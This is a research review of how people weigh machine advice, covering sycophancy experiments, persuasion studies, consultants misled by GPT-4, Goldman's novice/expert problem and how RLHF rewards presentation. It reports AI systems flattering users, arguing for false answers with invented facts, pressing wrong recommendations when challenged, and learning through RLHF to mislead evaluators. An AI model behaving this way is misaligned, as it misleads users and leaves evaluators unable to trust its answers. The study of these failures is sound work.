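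Flattery, another feature of manner, was more strongly associated with success than any other strategy that Jones and colleagues identified in their conversations. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so persuaders may have used it mainly when the conversation was already going well. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion.

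### Agreeable advice and economic choices

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, and it can arise in post-training. If a chatbot tells people that their first idea is right, they might give its advice too much weight and end up further from a sensible decision. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks from economics and neighbouring fields. They took the tasks from an earlier study, which kept them from choosing ones that suited a particular result.

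Several tasks resemble questions on which people might want political or economic advice. In one, participants rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. In others, they estimated a tax bill, divided money between savings and shares, or decided how much of a prize to redistribute from the winner of a competition to the loser. Most tasks involved real money.

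Each person completed ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending another participant a substantial amount of money or little to nothing. The researchers then assigned them at random to decide at once, talk with an ordinary chatbot, or talk with one prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

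The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's first leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. Even so, talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. In the control group, their average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary in a task). The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed reliably in ten tasks and widened in one, where the evidence was borderline.

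Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart.

The most likely explanation is that even an agreeable answer told people something they had overlooked. While 62 per cent of the considerations supported the user, the user was less likely to have thought of the other 38 per cent. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra time to think does not explain the result well, because the gap narrowed less when the chatbot raised more supporting considerations. If people had simply been rebelling against flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought them closer together than the ordinary one, but it did not.

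It did the opposite. With that chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without any conversation. It also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, although that difference was not always reliable, and it made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary chatbot did.

Participants, however, rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and they found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time. The narrowing was larger among participants who used AI at least weekly, so regular use had not obviously made them more vulnerable.

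These results give people good reason to consult a machine on economic choices, even if the machine is imperfect. They are a limited guide to politics, because none of the tasks concerned a party or a candidate, and people may defend their first opinions harder on those subjects. Questions like the one on inflation also have no right answer, so closer agreement does not show that anyone chose better. People might have considered an argument they had neglected, or both sides might have moved towards a position the model's answers happened to favour. Nor can a three-minute conversation show what happens to someone who returns to the same agreeable adviser for months.

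### Advisers that are always wrong

An adviser's track record should be the best guide to how much weight its next piece of advice deserves. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had students discuss five questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to invent facts. On the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the last question, which the student had felt unsure about, the model always argued against the student's answer. The researchers warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment repeated the procedure without revealing the correct answers.

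In the third experiment, only some students, chosen at random, received this feedback, and the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. For all three experiments, the table shows the share of students who switched to the model's answer on the last question, counting only full conversations.

| Student's own answer to the last question | Feedback | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
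|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to rely less on the model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Even with feedback, learning was incomplete, since most students who felt unsure still followed the model's recommendation after it had made four errors in a row. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because one can choose the answer it didn't recommend.

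The conversations also raised confidence without raising accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while the share of correct answers went from 51 to 47 per cent.

Students had some ability to detect false arguments. On the first question, before the model had a track record, it persuaded 84 per cent of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. But those were questions students felt confident about, and when they felt unsure, false arguments worked as well as true ones. This is a problem for advice because people mostly ask about things they do not know.

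Even without feedback, students thought the always-correct model was wrong less often than the others, yet they followed all of them equally. Students who got feedback knew that the worst model was usually wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. This difference matters when choosing an adviser, because one that lacks knowledge may be wrong only on some subjects, while one with other aims may be accurate until misleading people serves those aims.

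The experiments are a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers built this assistant to deceive and real assistants are seldom wrong every time. They are better evidence that people need outside information to notice that an adviser is unreliable. Even outside information may not be enough. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues also got feedback after every answer, and explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. Feedback on a model that is right about 70 per cent of the time can teach people how accurate it is on average without showing them which prediction will be wrong next.

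### When people discount machines and when they prefer them

Earlier studies of computer advice seem to contradict each other. According to Jones and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people sometimes trust computers less than is rational (algorithm aversion), while Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people trust them too much in other circumstances (algorithm appreciation).

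Studies disagree partly because they judge people's reliance on advice against different standards. A weight of 0.5 is too low for an adviser that deserves 0.8 and too high for one that deserves 0.2. Results also depend on whether researchers measure what people think of an adviser or how much they use its advice. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

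The most important factor in the newer experiments is whether people have seen the machine make a mistake. Jones and colleagues found that students' trust in the model was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected students to distrust the model until it proved itself. Their fourth experiment used feedback and compared a model with human advisers. People followed the model's advice 83 per cent of the time and the humans' advice 65 per cent. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the humans.

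The quiz by Liu and colleagues suggests that bad advice reduces people's later compliance more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right one, compliance was 60.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. With human persuaders it barely differed, at 59.1 and 60.0 per cent. Claude's lead over people was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers did not know whether their partner was a machine, so prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain this, though some may have guessed. The LLMs' chats also repeated the same sentence patterns more than the human ones did, which may have made their tactics easier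 to recognise.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much weight they give machine advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the more confident students were at the start, the less often the model persuaded them. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Confidence protects people from bad advice when it is justified, but otherwise leads them to disregard good advice.

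Aversion is therefore most likely when people know a subject, or think they do, and see the adviser fail at it. Weather forecasts are close to this case because people can check them the same day. People are more likely to trust a machine too much when they ask about an unfamiliar subject and never learn the outcome. Much political and economic advice is like this, because a policy's effects may take years to appear and have many causes.

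### When many people use the same adviser

The best weight for one person to give machine advice may not be the best for a group. Elections, markets and committees combine many judgements, and much of their accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. If one voter expects too much of a policy and another too little, their average can be closer to the truth than either, but averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

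Suppose n people each make an estimate with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average estimate is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Only the second part shrinks as the group grows. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.307 times that of one person, so the average is as accurate as one from about three independent people. Adding a million more people would hardly help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.3 times σ².

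A shared adviser creates this kind of correlation. Suppose 100 officials make independent errors, typically of one percentage point. They all consult the same machine, whose typical error is half a point, and each gives its advice a weight of 0.8, which minimises an individual's error. Each official's typical error falls from 1 point to about 0.45. But the machine's error is now part of every estimate, so the correlation between any two officials' errors is 0.8. The group's average estimate has a typical error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.10 if nobody had consulted the machine. Even if all 100 officials agreed on a figure, it would be only slightly more reliable than one official's estimate.

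The loss depends on the officials having been independent to begin with, which is a generous assumption, because people who read the same newspapers and trained on the same textbooks already share errors. If the officials' errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average would have a typical error of 0.55 points without the machine and 0.42 with it. Consulting the machine would then help both the individuals and the group. Whether a shared machine adviser makes collective decisions worse therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much variety of judgement it replaces.

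The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann observed is compatible with either outcome. Errors on tasks with a correct answer became smaller, which benefits individuals, but the researchers did not report whether the remaining errors had become more alike. A sycophantic chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves their opinions further apart than a franker adviser would, so it may spread fewer shared errors but also correct fewer of the errors people started with.

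Consulting several machines would reduce the problem only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Good's single oracle under the United Nations would be the extreme case, since every government would receive the same mistake at once and have no rival forecast to compare it with.

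## Why well-presented advice is hard to check

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned to distrust a bad adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. A minister who cuts a tariff won't find out whether that was right for years, and perhaps never will. The minister has to judge the advice by other signs, and a machine adviser can easily produce several of them.

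### Testing a program and testing a policy

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for code that sorts customers by the date of their last order. The programmer runs it on a few lists and sees within seconds whether it works. If it doesn't, they change one line and run it again on the same lists, so any difference in the result comes from that line. Nobody disputes what the correct order is. Code can pass this test and still contain a security flaw, but the test result doesn't depend on how well the chatbot described the code.

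Suppose a city council asks the same chatbot whether to cap rents. The council will wait years to find out whether landlords build less. Interest rates, wages and migration also affect rents and will change in that time, and the council will never see what rents would have been without the cap. Even if it learns that existing tenants paid less while newcomers searched longer for a home, its members may still disagree about whether the cap was a good idea, because they weigh the two groups' interests differently.

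Bad advice can look successful because no one can observe what would have happened without it. In an invented case, an adviser recommends a hiring subsidy and predicts that unemployment will fall from 6 to 5 per cent. The government pays the subsidy, and unemployment falls as predicted. If it would have fallen to 4.5 per cent without the subsidy, the advice left unemployment higher than it would have been, even though the forecast was right.

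Some advice is easier to check. A government can offer a training scheme to randomly chosen applicants and compare them with the rest, and anyone can compare a forecast of next month's inflation with the official figure. Advice is hardest to check when it concerns a large decision that a country makes only once, which is also when people would most like a wise adviser.

### Judging an argument one cannot follow

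Laypeople had trouble checking the advice of human experts long before machines gave advice. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion in the field that they trust enough to decide who is right. He discusses five kinds of evidence such a person might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

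A layperson can check only part of the argument for a policy. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the layperson can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if only experts can. In an argument for a rent cap, a claim about how much rents rose last year is exoteric, because official statistics record the increase. The claim that landlords barely reduce building when rents fall is esoteric for most readers. Even readers who accept it may not know how strongly it supports a cap.

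Goldman thinks laypeople can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Drawing on work by Scott Brewer, Goldman adds in a footnote that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can sell it at a high price, as among the sophists and in adversarial legal systems.

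A language model makes this inference much weaker. It can answer every objection to a rent cap within seconds and, if asked, do the same for the opposite case. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, calls settling the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising", because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. The paper also expresses doubt that judging the experts instead will reliably give a layperson a better justified opinion.

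### When a good argument costs nothing to produce

A good argument used to be better evidence of knowledge because it took work to produce. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea in a 1973 paper about hiring. Employers cannot directly see how productive an applicant will be. If education takes less effort or money for productive people, they may find it worth getting when less productive people do not. Employers can then learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

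The same reasoning applies to a polished report. It separates good analysis from bad when

cost of the report with good analysis < value of being believed < cost of the report without it

Suppose a consultant gains £10,000 if readers believe their report (the figures here are invented). A consultant who has studied the problem can write a convincing report with £4,000 worth of time. One who hasn't would need £15,000 worth to invent a coherent case, so they don't try, and readers can take a convincing report as a sign of study. If a language model lets either consultant produce the report for £50, both will do so, and the report no longer helps readers tell them apart.

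Good presentation has never been a sure sign of good analysis, since clever people have always been able to argue for conclusions they had not examined. AI now makes such arguments easier to produce. Wojtowicz's *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* describes the concern that AI will allow governments and firms to manipulate beliefs at virtually no cost. The paper treats persuasion by information as a mathematical problem to explain why it has been hard for people to produce.

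A model can also argue skilfully for false conclusions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a study in which 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that had almost all its safeguards removed. The researchers told the model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. It tried to persuade people as instructed in 97 per cent of conversations when assigned to argue for the theory and 98 per cent when assigned to argue against it. The study found that it could persuade people to believe as well as to doubt. In one conversation about "chemtrails", the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft, the ordinary GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant went from mild concern to calling for collective action. A later corrective message reversed the change.

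### How polish changes what people accept

Better presentation can help good proposals and still leave people accepting a worse set overall. In an invented example, a reader considers 100 proposals, half of them good. The reader accepts 70 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones when the presentation is plain, but 90 per cent of the good ones and 75 per cent of the bad ones when it is polished. The last two rows of the table apply the same acceptance rates to an adviser whose proposals are good 90 per cent of the time.

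| Good proposals out of 100 | Presentation | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Plain | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 50 | Polished | 45 | 37.5 | 45% |
| 90 | Plain | 63 | 3 | 5% |
| 90 | Polished | 81 | 7.5 | 8% |

When half the proposals are good, polish leads the reader to accept 10 more good proposals and 22.5 more bad ones. The reader gains only if the harm from a bad proposal is less than about 44 per cent of the benefit from a good one. When 90 per cent are good, polish leads the reader to accept 18 more good proposals and 4.5 more bad ones, so the reader gains if the harm from a bad proposal is less than four times the benefit from a good one.

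Good's box is therefore worth having if the adviser is nearly always sensible, but a reader who sees only the polished version of its advice cannot tell whether the adviser is that reliable.

### Consultants with a persuasive assistant

The acceptance rates in the table are made up, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured something similar at the Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy. They gave 373 consultants interviews and a spreadsheet of data from a fictional company and asked which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

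Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the introduction. The two AI groups finished 18 and 30 per cent sooner, respectively. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong answer.

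Other consultants and business students graded each recommendation from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They did not know which brand was right, so they were in much the same position as Goldman's layperson. Recommendations from the two AI groups scored 17.9 and 25.1 per cent higher than those from consultants without AI, and both right and wrong answers scored higher. Without AI, right answers averaged 5.95 points and wrong ones 5.3. Adding the estimated gain from GPT-4 brings the wrong ones to about 7, so a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would usually have looked better than a right one written without it. This comparison is rough because only 105 consultants gave wrong answers.

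The experiment does not show how often GPT-4 misleads consultants in ordinary work, because it included only one case of this kind, which the researchers designed to be difficult for the model. On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, 385 other consultants completed over 12 per cent more of the work with it, and graders rated the results more than 30 per cent higher. These gains make the problem harder for users, because a consultant who has just had excellent help from the model has good reason to trust it on the next task and may see no sign that this task is different.

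An obvious precaution is to question the adviser. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first study, examines what happened when consultants did this. The task was again to recommend one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment. Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. If the 72 were among the 244, about seven in ten consultants never challenged the model in a way the researchers counted.

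Users' challenges to GPT-4 included checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing outright. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 challenges and claims that GPT-4 responded to every one by arguing harder. Walsh's fuller account describes the same tendency but doesn't claim that GPT-4 always responded this way.

According to Walsh, GPT-4 first responded to consultants' challenges with more statistics supporting its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider range of appeals. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced enough unrequested data and analysis to overwhelm users.

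The researchers classified the replies using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included showing calculations, admitting an error but calling it minor, and shifting the blame, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant, copying their wording and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

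These codes describe how GPT-4 argued, not whether it argued badly. A human analyst who is right will also answer a challenge with more figures, and may apologise for an unclear chart while standing by the conclusion. The replies are a problem here because the recommendation was often wrong. The consultants also chose when to object, so the coding alone cannot show whether questioning the model made them more likely to accept a bad answer than staying silent would have.

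Downes (2026) objects that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he is not sure the case has a correct answer. He writes that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's judgement, and that models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say their case has an objectively correct recommendation, and more than four in five consultants without AI found it, which weakens his doubt about the answer. But the consultants might agree partly because they share training in business cases, and few political questions have a known correct answer to check against.

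The age of the model used in the consultants' study is a more serious limitation. No one appears to have repeated the study with a model from 2026, and tests of models released after the original GPT-4 suggest a different fault, which is that they can give way when users argue with them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini switched to a user's rival answer in 4.2 per cent of cases when the user gave only the answer, 17.4 per cent with shortened reasoning, and 37.6 per cent with full reasoning. GPT-4.1 accepted the rival answer in 36.2 per cent of cases when a user presented it as a rebuttal, but in 26.5 per cent when the model compared the two answers as a neutral judge. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the correct answer only about 27 per cent of the time after sustained misleading persuasion.

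Questioning an adviser helps a user check its advice only if the adviser withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones. An adviser that always gives way is therefore no easier to check than one that never does. If it withdraws 40 per cent of both its right and wrong answers, the user learns nothing from a withdrawal, and a user who presses hard enough will end up with a machine's endorsement of their own first opinion. To find out whether a newer model is better, researchers would have to challenge its right and wrong answers equally hard and compare how often it withdraws each.

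### Evidence from outside the conversation

Goldman's other kinds of evidence concern the adviser more than the argument. A user might ask a second machine and feel reassured when it agrees. Whether this should reassure them depends on why it agrees. For Goldman, the relevant quantity is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the agreement would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. With a claim H, one adviser X and another adviser Y, the combined ratio is

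[P(X accepts H | H true) / P(X accepts H | H false)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H false)]

Suppose a user thinks a claim H is as likely to be true as false, and each machine accepts true claims 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent of the time. After one machine accepts H, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If a second machine reaches its answer independently and also accepts H, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second machine just copies the first one's answer, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

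Machines that learned from much the same text will often fall in between. If the second machine repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges independently the other half, it accepts the claim in 90 per cent of cases where the first correctly accepted it and in 60 per cent of cases where the first was fooled. Its agreement then raises the odds that the claim is true only to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Users rarely know which of these situations they are in.

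In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can add something, for example when the follower has compared several experts and chosen the best one, which gives others a reason to trust that expert. Two models that learned the same error from the same web pages have made no such choice, so Goldman's caution still applies to them.

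Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement among experts, because established authorities certify people who have shown that they know the field's methods and basic facts. A machine adviser's nearest equivalents are its scores on examinations and standard tests. These scores are useful, but they are weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Someone who passes a hard economics examination can usually also notice when an interview contradicts a spreadsheet, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. The consultants' case shows that a model can handle the figures well and still overlook an interview that contradicts them.

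Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader who knows who paid for a study can allow for this. A language model has no financial interests of its own, but the company that runs it does, and the model can also have biases that benefit nobody, which a user would not find by asking only who stood to profit. Researchers writing in Harvard Business Review asked ChatGPT for strategic business advice and found biases that remained, in a test of more than 15,000 trials, even when they described the organisation in detail. Reversing the order of the options made the biased answer 19 per cent less likely.

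Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A statement that only experts can check today can become one that anyone can check later. For example, only an expert can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day can look up and see. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can see that it works again after an expert has treated it. Goldman adds that it should recover faster than untreated systems do. That comparison is usually missing for national policies, because we cannot observe the same country without the policy.

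A juror cannot collect an expert witness's past record, but anyone with access to a model can test it on a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon. Those answers must not have been in its training data, or the test will measure memory. The results are also useful only to the extent that the test questions resemble the one the user needs answered. Test questions have answers that can be checked, while the first results of a policy may arrive after the company has replaced the model that recommended it. The new version may also be less accurate, as the newer GPT-4o was in the persuasion experiments.

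### When deferring to a machine is rational

Following advice one cannot check can still be reasonable. Goldman argues, against the philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind. A patient who cannot explain why a drug works may have good reasons to believe that the doctor can, and so to rely on the doctor. Tyler Burge, another philosopher Goldman discusses, holds that people need no such reasons and may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons against it. That rule cannot settle a case in which two experts contradict each other.

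If a machine is the better judge, people who insist on their own view will make more mistakes than if they deferred to it. Suppose an official answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 65 right, a machine gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. On average they will disagree on 41 questions, with the machine right on 28 and the official right on 13. Reading the machine's explanation is better than simply deferring only if it helps the official pick out enough of those 13, and the experiments on false claims and explanations give little reason to expect that it will.

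The argument reverses if the machine is less accurate on the subject in question. Suppose the same machine is right 80 per cent of the time in general but only 55 per cent on housing policy. It will then be wrong in about 60 per cent of its disagreements with the official, so the official would do better alone. The official cannot detect the lower accuracy from how its answers are written, because those on housing will be as fluent as the rest.

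To defer rationally, the recipient needs evidence, independent of the machine's own presentation, that the machine is more accurate than they are on this kind of question. They also need to know what goals its recommendation serves. If the machine accurately forecasts what a rent cap would do to rents and building, the recipient has a reason to accept the forecast. To accept the recommendation, they must also know how the machine weighed the interests of tenants against those of newcomers, and find that weighting at least acceptable. Whether an elected body may hand such a judgement to a machine at all is a separate question about authority.

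People can often estimate a machine's accuracy on tax calculations and short-term forecasts, where they can look up a long series of results. They can't do this for a pension reform that a country attempts once in a generation, because there are too few similar cases. A government that defers to the machine on such a reform is assuming that a good record on easier questions will carry over.

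## How training on human approval rewards presentation

A machine adviser can write as fluently about subjects it often gets wrong as about subjects it handles well. This is partly because post-training favours answers that people approve of. People can only approve of what they notice in an answer, so this training can improve presentation without improving the advice.

### From comparisons to scores

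The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same question, A and B, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them. It gives every answer a score, r, and the developers adjust it until the scores match people's choices as closely as possible under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

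Two answers with equal scores should each win half of the comparisons between them. An answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73 per cent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse two ways of using the scores. In best-of-n selection, the model drafts n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method in their persuasion experiments, with a reward model that predicted changes of mind. Developers can also train the model itself towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is larger when developers train harder for reward.

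Neither method accounts for why people preferred an answer. Suppose two answers about a rent cap give equally good advice, but 60 per cent of raters prefer the one with more figures. The reward model matches their choices by scoring that answer about 0.4 points higher. If raters prefer better advice in only 55 per cent of comparisons, it scores only about 0.2 points higher. Adding figures then raises the score more than improving the advice does. Raters would reward the advice that turns out best, but they have to choose long before anyone knows which advice that is.

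### How much of the gain is quality

A simple model shows how selection divides its gains. Let an answer's score be its quality plus its presentation, each measured from the average answer. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_p². The variance of the score is then σ_q² + σ_p², and the expected score of the best of n answers is

e_n × √(σ_q² + σ_p²)

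where e_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 draws it is about 1.63.

Someone who knows only that an answer scored s should attribute the score to quality and presentation in proportion to their variances. The answer's expected quality is therefore s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_p²). This holds for the winning answer too, because selection looks only at the score. On average,

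gain in quality = gain in score × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_p²)

If quality and presentation both have a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 12 answers raises the score by about 2.3, and half of that gain comes from presentation. The quality gain of 1.15 is still worth having, since it is about 70 per cent of the 1.63 developers would gain if they could select on quality alone.

The result is worse when presentation varies more than quality, which may happen when a model's drafts all recommend much the same policy in very different styles. It is worse still when presentation and quality are negatively related, for example because raters dislike the qualifications that an accurate answer needs. The table gives the expected gains from choosing the best of 12 answers.

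| Presentation compared with quality | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies equally, unrelated | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Varies twice as much, unrelated | 3.64 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| Varies twice as much, correlation of −0.7 | 2.42 | −0.44 | 2.86 |

In the last row, selection makes the advice worse while the score rises. This happens whenever the correlation is below −σ_q/σ_p, which is −0.5 here. It cannot happen when quality varies at least as much as presentation.

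Under these assumptions, drafting more answers or training harder leaves the division between quality and presentation unchanged. Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, though. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any feature g of an answer, such as whether it endorses a false belief. Best-of-n selection changes the average of g by

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than this one, and the covariance is taken over those ordinary answers. When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on what those few are like. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong but so well presented that they outscore all the others. A user who receives one answer at random gets one of these 5 per cent of the time. A user who receives the best of 12 gets one 46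 per cent of the time.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Nobody instructed the models to mislead. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they imitated a hurried checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

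They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language to judge the answers, with a bonus for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the training reward, but barely changed the share of correct answers.

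Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers about the passages before the model was trained with the first reward model, and 65.1 per cent afterwards. The figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. In one of the three cases, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

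Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so lack of effort does not explain the result, but the work itself had changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up supporting the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence included plausible statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

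The models were far smaller than today's commercial assistants, and evaluators with more time might have found more of the errors. The programming task also used an imitation of human approval. But the evaluators in the passage task were in a position like that of someone who reads a policy brief before a meeting and has the source documents but no time to go through them.

### Where sycophancy comes from

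Agreement is a form of presentation that raters can recognise immediately, so training on human approval is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Answers selected with the reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 were more sycophantic than answers selected with a version of that reward model designed to avoid sycophancy.

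Newer evidence suggests that raters favour agreement less strongly than this explanation implies. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, published by Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries.

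Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, raters in the three collections favoured agreement by 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points, all larger than the overall figures. The collections differed most on invalid claims. When these were about morals or personal relations, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. On contested moral claims, which are closest to political argument, all three groups favoured agreement, by between 3.3 and 19.6 points.

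A weak preference can have a large effect once developers train on it. Leaving out ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.35. Suppose a reward model gives every agreeable answer that lead, and a model agrees with a certain false claim half the time before training. Under the exp(βr) rule, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 59 per cent, and β = 5 raises it to 85 per cent. This is only an illustration, because a real reward model would also give some credit for correcting the claim.

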